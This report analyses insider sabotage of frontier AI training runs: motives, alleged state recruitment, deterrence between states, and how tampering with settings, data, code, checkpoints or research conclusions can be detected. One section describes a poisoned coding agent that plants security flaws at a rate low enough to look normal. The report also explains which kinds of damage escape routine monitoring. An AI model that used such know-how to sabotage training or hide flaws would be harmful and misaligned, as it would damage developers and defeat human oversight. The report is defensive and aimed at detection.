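Critics can object that the analogy between human insiders and AI agents does not extend to motive and deterrence. Banerjee and Aarne give ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as the motives of human insiders, who risk criminal prosecution if caught. An agent can't lose a career or go to prison, and a manager can't notice its resentment at a team meeting. Any harmful goal it has probably emerged in training, so a background check would not find it.

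This objection applies to measures that depend on character or fear of punishment, but not to restrictions on access. Unlike with an employee, developers can also record everything an agent reads and writes, put it back in the same situation many times, or test copies of it, as in Anthropic's blind audit of sabotaging models. It seems sensible to restrict agents at least as much as new employees, and to base any trust in them on tests.

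Agent-written code also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a change. When an engineer writes the code, investigators can start with the name in the version history. When an agent writes it, one person may have given the instruction, another set the agent's permissions and a third approved the result. An engineer who asked for something harmful can claim that the agent made a mistake, which is the same explanation an honest engineer might give.

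The agent may itself have been poisoned. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, poisoned public code ends up in a coding agent's training data, and the agent then plants security flaws in its users' software at a rate low enough to look normal. If an AI developer used such an agent on its own training code, the outsider who poisoned the public code would gain an insider's position without recruiting anyone.

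Developers can preserve some accountability by requiring a named person to accept each agent-written change, and by storing the instructions and the agent's activity record where that person can't edit them. Investigators could then see whether the harmful part came from the instructions or from the agent. This works only if the named person has read and understood the change. When agents produce more code than people can review, that person may accept changes that nobody has understood.

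## Motives, recruitment by states and the dispute over likelihood

An insider's motive for sabotaging a training run affects what they would damage and how long the damage would have to stay hidden. Banerjee and Aarne list grievance, conviction and recruitment by a foreign state as insiders' motives. Money and rivalry are two others, although Banerjee and Aarne doubt that money leads many attackers to tamper with models.

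### Five motives

An employee with a grievance wants to hurt the employer, a manager or a colleague. A crashed job or a missed deadline does that well, and the damage can be obvious as long as nobody can tell who caused it. The resentment that ByteDance attributed to its intern would fit this pattern. A saboteur with this motive may need to hide their role for only a few days, or until they have left the company.

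A financial motive would lead to a different kind of damage. A competitor might pay an insider to make a model late or mediocre, and the damage would have to last until the competitor's own model was on sale, which could take months. Banerjee and Aarne point out that criminals can earn more from ransomware or stolen weights, with less technical effort. This argument applies well to criminal gangs but less well to a competitor, which would gain market share from the sabotage, though it would also risk ruin if anyone found out.

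Rivals inside a company usually compete for computing time or over whose method goes into the large run, so the natural target for sabotage is the other person's experiment. The sabotage only has to go unnoticed until managers choose between the methods, perhaps a few weeks, because few people return to a rejected method.

An insider who thinks the work is dangerous would want to delay it. Crashing the run would achieve little, since the K2 Team had to restart its flagship model's training from before the latest checkpoint 40 times and still finished. The insider would need to do slower, less obvious damage, such as making the model disappointing enough that managers change course, and keep it hidden through the run and the months of decisions that follow. They would also have a reason to leave the safety tests alone, because a false pass could lead to the release of the model they fear.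 The nearest public example is Poison Fountain, whose members claim to work for AI companies but attack from outside.

A state may want to delay a rival's training run, or it may want the rival to trust a bad model or spend years on the wrong method. It would want its role to stay secret even after someone discovered the damage, because exposure would harm its diplomatic relations and might provoke retaliation. A state also has reasons to avoid sabotage. A well-placed employee can supply information for years, and sabotage puts that at risk. A state that plans to steal the finished weights also wants the model to work well.

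Sabotage is much less likely to succeed the longer it must go unnoticed. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each week of noticing a piece of damage. The damage would go unnoticed through a three-week decision 86 percent of the time, a twelve-week run 54 percent of the time and a full year only 7 percent of the time. If the weekly chance were half a percent, it would go unnoticed for the year 77 percent of the time. In practice the weekly chance varies, since people are more likely to look closely when a run finishes or a result disappoints. Still, even modest routine checks should be most effective against patient attackers, who also have the most ambitious aims.

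These motives can combine. A foreign recruiter may offer money to an employee who already feels badly treated, and the employee may never learn who is paying.

### Slowing dangerous work in secret

Conviction is the only one of these motives that many people would consider honourable, so it also raises an ethical question. Employees who object to their company's work can refuse to do it, resign, warn the board or take evidence to a regulator or journalist. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo about the danger of China infiltrating the company and later shared it with some board members, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. He was worried about theft rather than catastrophe, but he raised his concern with people who could respond to it.

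Covertly slowing the work makes a model worse, gives the developer a false picture of it, or both. Open objection and whistleblowing do neither, though open objection can be very disruptive and whistleblowing may break a confidentiality agreement.

The case for covert slowing rests on the size of the possible harm. If a training run had even a modest chance of killing many people, a delay that gave others time to develop safeguards could be worth far more than the money it cost the employer. Refusing to work may achieve nothing if another engineer takes over, and complaining may not help either. Reuters' sources said that some of the OpenAI staff who raised security concerns concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Most people also accept secret obstruction in extreme cases, such as an official who deliberately loses files to keep a murderous regime from finding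 its victims.

The official in that example knows what will happen to the people in the files. An engineer who fears a future model is making a forecast, and secrecy prevents colleagues who might show that the forecast is wrong from doing so. The problem gets worse as more people have access. If each person acts on their own judgement, the most alarmed one decides what happens to the project, even if everyone else has good reasons to disagree. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

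The sabotage may also do harm. If the engineer works for one of the more careful developers, slowing it down helps less careful ones catch up. A developer that caught a saboteur among its safety-minded staff would have reason to keep all safety-minded staff away from its most important runs, including those who would have objected openly. Sabotaged systems can also behave unpredictably, so the engineer might make the model less safe while trying to delay it.

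Covert slowing is therefore hard to justify except in very rare circumstances. The engineer would need strong evidence of the danger, no remaining way to raise it openly, and good reason to believe the delay would be long enough for others to make use of it. Even an engineer who was right about the danger would often fail to meet the last condition. People can reject sabotage and still think the company is behaving badly, and an employee who loses a career by speaking out has at least given others something they can check.

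### The recording device at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, a criminal case involving OpenAI made recruitment by foreign states a public issue. On 30 September the company's security team found an audio recorder in a conference room where executives held leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. The thumb-sized device was folded in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026). On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI had hired in July 2025.

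Prosecutors allege that he asked a workplace tool where the company's leaders met, and that someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about recording audio. The room had no camera in September, but in early October a newly installed one recorded him allegedly checking behind the television.

Investigators later found hundreds of audio files on his computer. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, prosecutors said dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them covering possible trade secrets. They also reported finding a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company.

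Alfozan, however, is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and has pleaded not guilty. In November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The court set the trial for 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

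The evidence about recruitment is thin. Prosecutors say that Alfozan was often in touch with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was making the recordings. His lawyer denies that he has any special or covert ties to the government. The Indian Express reports that a Saudi royal tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and that he searched for internal documents about OpenAI executives' visits to the country. An intelligence service might well begin with a job offer, but so do many honest employers, so the offer alone does not show that he was asked to spy. An AI company that treated foreign job offers as a sign of disloyalty would suspect much of its staff.

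Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter the conference room. If the allegations are true, his presence in the building and his ability to search internal documents mattered much more than his technical permissions. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The company made that statement early and had a reputation to protect, and the investigation was still going on in November. However, no one has publicly alleged that he tampered with a model.

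If the September recordings came from the device behind the television, it worked for weeks before anyone found it, even though it was a physical object in a room that executives used. A changed number in a configuration file would be much harder for a security team to find.

Better-established cases show that states recruit technology workers. A court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of secretly acting as an agent of a foreign government, and the Justice Department said that he took bribes and lied to investigators about them. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. Both cases concerned information rather than sabotage. This may be because states value a source inside a company too highly to risk losing them through sabotage, but it may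 also be because theft is easier to prove in court.

### How widely staff could read the code

Alfozan's arrest drew attention to older complaints about OpenAI's security. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that most of its code was in a single repository, so anyone who could access the code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, including sensitive ones. The repository was dense enough to deter some would-be attackers in the past, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, which many staff could search.

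OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The sources are anonymous and some of their complaints are years old, so their accounts are better evidence of the company's past practices than of its current ones.

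Broad access to read code helps a thief directly, but a saboteur also needs permission to change something that matters, or a colleague who will approve the change. Even so, at a company with one large shared repository, an employee on an unrelated team could pick up much of the inside knowledge that helps hide damage.

A complaint more relevant to sabotage came from three people who told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the company did not always test the changes for security problems. The sources worried that outsiders could exploit the resulting flaws, but an insider could also hide a harmful change among the routine ones. OpenAI says that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one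 source, an executive also moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. When a company restricts access, researchers find fewer of the mistakes in each other's code, and a falsified experiment is easier to sustain because fewer colleagues can examine it. A developer worried about sabotage should probably restrict write access before read access, while one worried about theft would do the reverse.

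### Sabotage as deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, makes the case that states would go beyond theft. It argues that if one country tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, ahead of everyone else, its rivals have a reason to stop the project. The country could lose control of the system, which would put every other country in danger, or it could keep control and may then be able to dominate them.

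Hendrycks and colleagues think that states could stop a rival's bid for AI dominance relatively easily, by methods ranging from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They argue that a government that expected such a response would not make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and claim that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

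A recruited employee would be an obvious way to degrade a training run but a poor way to deter a developer, because a threat only works if its target knows about it. A developer that blames a weak model on bad luck loses time but gains no reason to hold back. If the attacking state reveals that it has people inside, the developer will start looking for them. A state could threaten to sabotage a dangerous project without saying how, but its rival would have to believe the threat, and the most convincing proof is a past operation, which can't easily be repeated. Insider sabotage makes more sense as prevention, where a state slows its rival without making demands.

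Critics can also object that a rival's progress is hard to observe. Satellites show buildings and power lines, but not whether the researchers inside have found a better training method, so a state might strike too late or over a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency into data centres, but acknowledge that watching rival projects is among the problems with no purely technical solution. The complaints from OpenAI's staff support their case somewhat, since some of those workers believed foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. But deterrence that depends on poor security at AI companies becomes less stable whenever one of them improves its security.

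A more serious difficulty for the covert part of the proposal is that developers can repair the damage. Engineers can restart a crashed run from a checkpoint and replace bad data once they find it. Damage that goes unnoticed may set the developer back further, but the attacker can't be sure how far, or when the developer will notice. The value of a delay also depends on the size of the lead. A three-month delay would eliminate a two-month lead but only slightly reduce a two-year one. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that states have stronger options, since a destroyed data centre takes far longer to replace than a corrupted file. But deterrence would then depend on the threat of a military strike.

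A government that discovers sabotage may retaliate, perhaps against the wrong country, and the conflict could escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues warn, when discussing AI-assisted cyberattacks, that uncertainty about who is responsible could lead to severe conflict between great powers. For MAIM, they propose that states communicate escalation ladders clearly in advance, so that each side knows what response to expect, and that data centres be built far from population centres. The ladders would not help a government identify who sabotaged a training run.

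The Alfozan case is a small example of how quickly people can suspect foreign involvement. Within days of his arrest, the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, described the case in terms of foreign threats to American technology. About five weeks later, prosecutors said they had no evidence that Alfozan worked for a foreign government. If a frontier model had been seriously damaged, five weeks would be a long time for a government to wait before responding.

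Hendrycks and colleagues support their argument with historical examples. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These examples show that the temptation to act against a dangerous rival is real, but no government carried out either plan, so they also show states deciding to live with one.

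### Estimates of likelihood

Banerjee and Aarne give the most direct ratings of potential attackers. They consider nation states the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems, because states have strong strategic incentives, large resources and a record of similar operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely, because severe legal penalties deter them but their access and knowledge make success more feasible. The two groups overlap when a state recruits an employee.

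These ratings cover backdoors and secret loyalties as well as sabotage. On sabotage alone, Banerjee and Aarne are more sceptical. They think attackers are unlikely to invest substantial resources in it at current levels of AI capability, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and AI is not yet instrumental in developing weapons. They expect this to change if AI becomes central to weapons, and recommend preparing early.

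Their two reasons may not hold for long. In October 2026 Clayton called winning "the global super intelligence race" a national security prerogative. A press statement isn't proof of an urgent race, but foreign governments read such statements too. The reasons also apply only to states. An employee with a grudge doesn't need an arms race to have a motive, and one who fears the technology may become more willing to act as it improves.

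Banerjee and Aarne's scepticism is compatible with the claim that MAIM already exists, because successful deterrence would leave no sabotage to observe. This also makes the claim hard to test. If no state has sabotaged a frontier run, that may be because nobody has yet provoked one into doing so, because the attackers fear retaliation, or because they would rather steal the results. Evidence for deterrence would have to show that a government slowed its own AI programme because it feared sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues' general argument about incentives can't establish that.

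The risk from employees acting on their own depends heavily on how likely each one is to attempt sabotage, which nobody has measured. If 500 people at a developer could damage its training runs, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, the developer would face about a 5 percent chance of at least one attempt that year. Across ten such developers, the chance would be about 39 percent. If the individual chance were one in 100,000, those figures would fall to about 0.5 and 5 percent. Either assumption is compatible with the handful of public cases, since many attempts might never come to light.

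## Tampering with the run: settings, code, data and machines

An insider who tampers with a training run can stop it, slow it down, or let it finish but produce a worse model. People usually notice a stopped run within about an hour. They notice a slow one only if they know how fast it should be, and they may not notice a worse model until the final tests, if at all.

Most published research on these effects is based on accidents. Accidents are good evidence of what a wrong setting does to a model, because the setting has the same effect whether someone entered it by mistake or on purpose. They are less reliable for estimating how much sabotage a check would catch, because a saboteur can choose where to put a fault.

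### How soon each effect shows

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted the incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months at ByteDance, the company in the intern case. Most were failures with a clear error signal, which engineers could typically detect in about a minute. About 10 percent were hangs, in which a job stops making progress without reporting an error. The processors in a large job constantly wait for each other's results, so one stuck machine can hold up thousands, and the software may take 30 or 60 minutes to time out. ByteDance detects hangs sooner by monitoring network traffic and treating ten minutes without any as a warning.

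Engineers measure a run's speed by the share of the processors' theoretical capacity that it uses. A sudden drop is easy to see, but slowness from the start is harder to notice because there is no faster period to compare it with. In two of ByteDance's large runs, engineers began with a basic version of the training code and improved it as they went, which raised efficiency by 25 percent in one run and 58 percent in the other. To tell whether the first weeks were too slow, they would have needed an independent estimate of how fast the machines could run.

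A worse model is the hardest effect to notice. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 13 combinations of model and training framework (a shared software package that developers build on) at Amazon and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning training continued without an error and the loss kept falling. At least 16 of those were in runs that also passed the team's checks on whole runs. The loss can keep falling even when the data is wrong or the model is improving more slowly than it should.

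Comparing one part of the training at a time with a trusted reference worked better. These checks were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. The main points of control all leave records that allow such comparisons, provided that the person who made a change can't also edit its record.

| Point of control | What a wrong value does | Record it leaves | Routine check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and schedule | Instability or slow learning | Configuration file; rate logged at each step | Plot the logged rate against the approved schedule |
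| Batch size | Wastes data or processor time | Configuration file; token and step counts | Divide tokens processed by steps taken |
| Numerical precision | Loses small updates or slows the run | Configuration file; number formats in the checkpoint | Recalculate one step at higher precision |
| Data mixture and order | Weak abilities; loss spikes | File lists, checksums and mixture weights | Count tokens by source; track the loss on each kind of text |
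| Code that splits the work | Wrong updates, hangs or slow steps | Version history; list of library versions | Compare one step with a simpler program |
| Checkpoints | Lost progress or a wrong restart | Save and load logs; checksums | Compare the loaded state with the saved one |
| Job scheduling | Delay | Scheduler log with account and time | Match every stop to a stated reason |

### Learning rate, batch size and precision

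At each step, the training program works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, explain what happens when the learning rate is too high, so that the weights move too far. If the loss is pictured as a landscape, a long step across a narrow valley overshoots the floor and lands higher up the other side. For a simplified version of training, they show that small errors die away only if

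*η* < 2/*λ*

where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the curvature of the landscape in its steepest direction, after the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) has rescaled it. Curvature is very high early in training and then falls, so healthy runs start with a low rate and raise it gradually, in what engineers call the warmup. Zhou and colleagues cut the warmup to 16 steps on models with 93 million and 170 million parameters. The loss stalled in every run at about the point where the warmup ended, and higher peak rates produced higher spikes.

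A learning rate that is too low makes the model learn less from each token, without causing spikes. *Predictable Scale* (2025) found that the loss is fairly flat around the best learning rate and batch size, and rises further away on either side. Small errors therefore do little damage. To do serious damage with these settings, an insider has to move them well away from the approved values, and anyone who compares the log with the plan will see the change. The program might still log one rate and apply another. Wen and colleagues address this by using the approved settings to recalculate the weight changes independently.

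A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy because it averages over more text. But a batch that is too large gives the model fewer updates from the same data, and one that is too small makes the processors spend more of their time coordinating instead of calculating. In Zhou and colleagues' theory, the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so a reviewer approving a change to one needs to check the other.

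Changing the batch size partway through training can cause a short spike in the loss, as *COPUS* (2026) reports for a system that adjusts batch size during a run. When the system increases the batch size, it also raises the learning rate, but the optimiser scales its updates by a running average of past gradients, which takes a few steps to adjust. The model then recovers on its own. An engineer who sees such a spike can check whether an approved change explains it.

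Numerical precision is the number of digits the computer keeps for each value. Lower precision saves memory and speeds up training, but small updates can be lost to rounding, just as adding a penny changes nothing in an account kept in whole pounds. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the program stored and updated the weights in a 16-bit format. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step, 92 percent did not, yet the loss looked normal. Recalculating the step in higher precision reveals the missing updates. Needlessly high precision doesn't harm the model, but it slows the run and uses more memory.

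A loss spike alone is weak evidence that anyone has changed a setting. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), a study of low-precision training, compared two small runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Only one of them had spikes.

### Training data

The data mixture determines how much of each kind of text a model sees, and the order determines when. Developers normally shuffle the data so that each batch resembles the whole mixture. A model trained on too little mathematics will be weak at it, however well the rest of the run goes. A planned change of mixture usually shows in the loss, as it did for the K2 flagship and for the language model in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). A similar change in the loss when no change of mixture was planned would need an explanation.

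The Mellum2 team also had trouble with the order of its data. It sorted the samples by a code computed from their text. Identical samples have identical codes, so duplicates ended up at the same position in every section of the data, and the loss spiked at regular intervals. Two more spikes, right at the start, came from passages with almost no variety, such as a single repeated token. The team worked out what caused the regular spikes but left the duplicates in, because they would have been hard to remove from data it had already prepared.

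Some data faults barely affect the loss. A loss mask marks the tokens that a model should learn from. For one model that Wen and colleagues tested, the mask left out the token that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop but otherwise worked as usual. They caught this by running every example through the training software and comparing the result with one built from the official template. This check can confirm that the data is formatted correctly, but not that its content is true.

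*Development-time threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends storing a hash, a kind of checksum, for each piece of data and rechecking it regularly. This reveals later edits but not data that was already bad when the hash was stored. Like Banerjee and Aarne, OWASP considers sabotage through poisoned data relatively easy to detect, but it seems harder to detect when it affects one of the many abilities that a developer rarely or never tests.

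### Code that splits the work

A frontier model is too large for one processor, so the training code divides the weights and data among thousands and combines the partial results. If it combines the results wrongly, some weights get bad updates while the rest train normally. Wen and colleagues found a case in which the code added up the same gradient twice across eight processors, so one group of weights received a gradient eight times the correct size.

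Testing the model alone misses most faults of this kind. *torchtest2* (2026), a tool that checks a model before training begins, could have caught only 3 of the 18 silent training errors in a public collection. Most of the other 15 were in the surrounding software, such as the training loop, the data loader or the code that connects the processors.

Watching the loss is also slow. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to produce a 3 percent difference in the loss. The paper's method can find a fault in one step. It gives the distributed program and a simple single-processor version the same starting weights and data, then compares their intermediate results part by part. The results never match exactly because computers round numbers, so the method first estimates how much difference rounding can cause by running the simple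 version twice, with tiny random changes to the second input. In Megatron-LM, a widely used framework, the method detected 11 known faults and 3 new ones.

The comparison is of little use if the insider also wrote the simple version. Wen and colleagues accept only references that the code under test did not produce. They made this rule for accidental bugs, but it matters even more for deliberate ones. They also found that 27 of their 61 problems came from software that the frameworks depend on. A developer that reviews only its own code changes would miss such problems, so it needs to record the exact version of every library and compare that list with the approved one.

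### Checkpoints, scheduling and machines

Besides the weights, a checkpoint stores the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the current point in the learning-rate schedule. If one of these is restored incorrectly after a restart, training usually continues without raising an error. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the optimiser lost its step count, and the loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7 percent, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02 percent. Comparing the loaded state with the saved one, bit by bit, reveals the fault before training resumes. After changing the code, ByteDance's engineers sometimes roll training back several steps to confirm that the new version reproduces the old losses exactly.

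The job scheduler decides which jobs run, when, and on which machines. Someone with enough control over it can stop a job, keep it waiting or assign it poor machines. This delays the model without making it worse. The one act Tian has admitted, shutting down another intern's program, had this kind of effect.

Training jobs stop so often that one more stop attracts little attention. Faults and deliberate changes split one ByteDance job on 1,000 processors into 28 runs over ten days. Across the company's platform, engineers interrupted jobs by hand 9,582 times in three months. A log of who stopped each job is useful only if somebody expects a reason for each stop.

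Machines can also slow a run or corrupt its calculations. Wan and colleagues traced one slowdown to a diagnostic tool that had accidentally removed a speed setting from the processors. ByteDance checks for machines that calculate wrongly by having each one run a single training step of a reference model with the same weights and input, and removes any that give a different answer. Hardware can also produce such errors without sabotage. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it was training its Gemini models.

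### Altered weights and replaced checkpoints

Changing the weights directly is a crude form of sabotage and one of the easier ones to catch. Training has adjusted billions of weights to work together, so random changes nearly always make the model's predictions worse. Banerjee and Aarne point out that weights set to zero are easy to spot. An engineer can detect added random noise by loading a suspect checkpoint, measuring its loss on the text used for the logged loss, and comparing the two.

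Checks on a training run should cover the value of the loss as well as the shape of its curve. Wen and colleagues found a loading error that swapped the rows and columns in some of the weight tables of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The tables were square, so a check on their dimensions could not catch the mistake. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. A model guessing at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12, so this was worse than chance. But the loss then fell, and the run passed the team's checks on whole runs, which covered stability but not the value of the loss.

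An insider could also replace a whole checkpoint, a threat that both OWASP and Banerjee and Aarne list. The substitute may be a separately trained model with no scrambled weights and a loss as low as the original's, so measuring its quality won't reliably reveal the swap. Comparing its checksum with one recorded when the program saved the original file can, as long as the insider could not also replace the recorded checksum.

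Swapping checkpoints is therefore more useful for subversion than for sabotage. Comparing losses and test scores can expose a weaker model that a saboteur has swapped in, just as it can expose scrambled weights.

Weights can also change when engineers convert a model between file formats, as they do before training and before release. Wen and colleagues test the second conversion by training for one step at a learning rate of zero. That step leaves the weights unchanged, so the exported weights must match the originals exactly.

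### What ten lost days would cost

If 100,000 processors that each cost $2 an hour stand idle for ten days, the developer loses 24 million processor-hours, worth $48 million. These inputs are illustrative. Real prices depend on the chip and the contract, and the loss is smaller if the developer finds other work for the machines.

A slowdown can cost as much. A run planned for 90 days takes 100 days at 90 percent of its proper speed, and the extra ten days cost $48 million.

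One can estimate the cost of a worse model from its compute-equivalent loss, the amount of training compute that the damage in effect wasted. The 90-day run costs 432 million dollars, so if the damaged model is only as good as one trained with 10 percent less compute, the loss is about 43 million dollars. This figure is much less certain than the other two because it depends on a forecast of how good the undamaged model would have been.

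Training runs normally lose some time to faults and restarts. ByteDance kept a three-month run on 9,600 processors productive up to 97 percent of the time. At that rate, the 90-day run in the example would lose just under three days, at a cost of about 13 million dollars, so ten idle days would stand out. Diagnosing a stoppage is also expensive. Wen and colleagues cite a study of another company's platform, where failures that needed expert attention took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose. A diagnosis that long would cost about 7 million dollars if all 100,000 processors sat idle.

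The delay may cost more than the idle machines. If the new model would bring in an extra $300 million a month, a ten-day delay postpones about $100 million of income. Much of that may arrive later, but some customers will choose a competitor's model in the meantime and stay with it. The next run may also start late, since it needs the same machines and many of the same people.

### What limits the damage

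Checkpoints limit the damage from most crashes. ByteDance's system can save one at every step while slowing training by less than 1 percent, so a crash loses little more than the time it takes to restart. Going back to an earlier checkpoint can also undo bad training. *COPUS* recounts that Google's engineers met roughly 20 loss spikes while training its PaLM model, and recovered by going back about 100 steps and skipping the data that had set off the spike. In the flagship run that *K2-Horizon* documents, 69 percent of the spike episodes in the first phase of pretraining and 35 percent in the second occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded, so they never affected the finished model.

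Rewinding helps only if the checkpoint predates the damage and the cause doesn't return. A fault in the code, the settings or the data comes back as soon as the run restarts. Ordinary instability can return too. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* found that skipping the bad batches and restoring an earlier state of the optimiser only postponed the instability.

Saboteurs are also limited by the number of people and programs that watch the main run. *K2-V2* (2025), on an earlier model in the K2 series, describes a severe spike at around step 464,000 that the monitoring caught immediately. An insider who crashes a frontier run or wrecks its loss curve will be noticed within minutes. But most of these people and programs watch the same few curves, and many of the silent faults at Amazon did not show up on them. One engineer reading a sample of the data would be more useful against a faulty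 loss mask than a hundred watching the loss.

Frontier models are also replaced quickly. DeepSeek's technical reports on V4 and V4.1-Flash, for example, appeared about three months apart. If an insider damages one model, most of the harm to its users ends when a better one replaces it. The harm continues if the next model inherits the fault. This can happen because developers reuse code, libraries and data from one run to the next, and some use existing models to write training text for new ones. Wen and colleagues found an error in one framework's export code that affected three models. A developer that scraps a damaged model without finding the cause may train its successor with the same fault.

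## Misdirected research: wrong conclusions that steer the large run

A thorough search can find a fault in a training run's code or data. But if the run was planned from false research, there may be no such fault to find, because the plan itself is wrong.

There appears to be no public case of an insider falsifying research to misdirect a frontier laboratory's training. The ByteDance dispute was about interrupted or altered training jobs, not false findings. Reasons to take the threat seriously come instead from how developers choose their methods and from comparisons with other fields.

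### From ablation to commitment

Researchers at a large developer have more ideas than they can try at full scale, so they drop most of them after ablations. They fit scaling laws to the rest, and managers then commit the large run to one combination of methods.

A lot can depend on the fit, as it did in the K2 Team's choice of data mixture. A simple scaling law has the form

*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*ᵅ

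where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of compute and *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. *A* and *α* are numbers that researchers estimate from the small runs. Suppose that *α* for a new method is really 0.050 but the fit gives 0.048, and that the large run will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest test. If the fitted curve is right at the largest test, it forecasts a loss for the large run that the method would really reach with only 759 times as much compute. The method therefore looks as though it wastes 24 percent of the compute, and could lose to a worse one.

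Honest researchers can make errors of this size too, because they estimate *α* from a limited number of noisy results. A wrong forecast is therefore poor evidence of tampering. Reviewers can check for it using the raw logs of the small runs, the fitting code and a list of every run the researchers launched, including those they left out of the fit. A colleague who repeats the fit from the raw logs can catch a false curve. If the logs are false, someone has to retrain some of the small models, and the number of repeats needed depends on how much the results vary by chance.

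### A bad method adopted or a good one rejected

An insider could make a bad method look good, leading the developer to use it in the large run, where it would affect every step. The developer might notice the problem if the finished model falls short of its forecast, or if researchers looking for improvements remove the method from a small model and find that the loss falls. But if the small runs used to make the forecast also included the bad method, the forecast may already reflect the harm, and the large model may match it.

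An insider could also make a good method look bad, so that the developer leaves it out of the large run. The run then goes smoothly and the model matches its forecast, but the model is worse than it would have been with the method. Engineers have no faulty component to find, and the only trace of the sabotage is an old experiment that few people have a reason to reopen.

The cost of several rejections can add up. Suppose an insider gets five methods rejected, each of which would have made the developer's compute 5 percent more effective. Together they would have made it 1.05⁵, or about 1.28, times as effective. Without them, the developer needs about 28 percent more compute to train an equally good model, so it wastes about 22 percent of the compute it uses. On a $432 million run, like the one in the earlier cost example, that is about $94 million, and the developer pays again on every later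 run until somebody retests the methods.

This calculation assumes the gains multiply, but methods often fix the same weakness, so their gains overlap. If each method adds half as much as the one before, the five together add about 10 percent.

A developer can look for false rejections by having different people retest a random sample of the ideas it has dropped. If it rejected 100 ideas in a year and five of them were good, a sample of ten would include at least one of the five 42 percent of the time, and a sample of 30 would do so 84 percent of the time. The retesters might still fail to recognise a good idea, and finding one would not show that anyone had lied about it. But it would recover the lost improvement, so retesting is worthwhile even for a developer with no saboteurs.

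### Obstruction that looks like bad management

An insider can also misdirect research without falsifying anything. A manager could delay a promising experiment until after the decision it was meant to inform, give most of the compute to a weak project, or send a sound method back for another review. The developer ends up with the same gap in its knowledge as if someone had faked a result.

The Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, recommended similar conduct to civilians in occupied Europe. Its *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944) deals mostly with physical damage, such as slashing tyres and draining fuel tanks, but it also describes sabotage that needs no tools and relies on "universal opportunities to make faulty decisions". The manual advises saboteurs in meetings to refer matters to large committees, reopen settled questions and urge caution. It advises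 managers to demand perfect work on unimportant products, give important jobs to inefficient workers and make three people approve what one could.

The manual acknowledges that accidents, delays and obstruction of this kind are common under normal conditions. It gives this as the reason the method should work, and suggests pleading ignorance or over-caution if anyone complains. For the same reason, a developer can't use the manual as a list of warning signs, since many loyal managers also behave this way. A manager at an AI company who asks for one more safety review may be obstructing the project, or may be the only person who has understood the problem.

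Looking for saboteurs can make this worse. The manual also suggests reporting imaginary spies to the police, since false suspicion wastes time and lowers morale. Extra approvals meant to stop an insider from acting alone also slow work, potentially so much that the manual recommends triple approval as a sabotage technique.

Obstruction leaves records from which a developer can see how long each experiment waited, who asked for each review, what the review found and whether the compute went to the projects managers had called most important. These records rarely reveal a motive, but the developer can give a stalled decision to someone else without knowing whether the first manager was disloyal or just slow.

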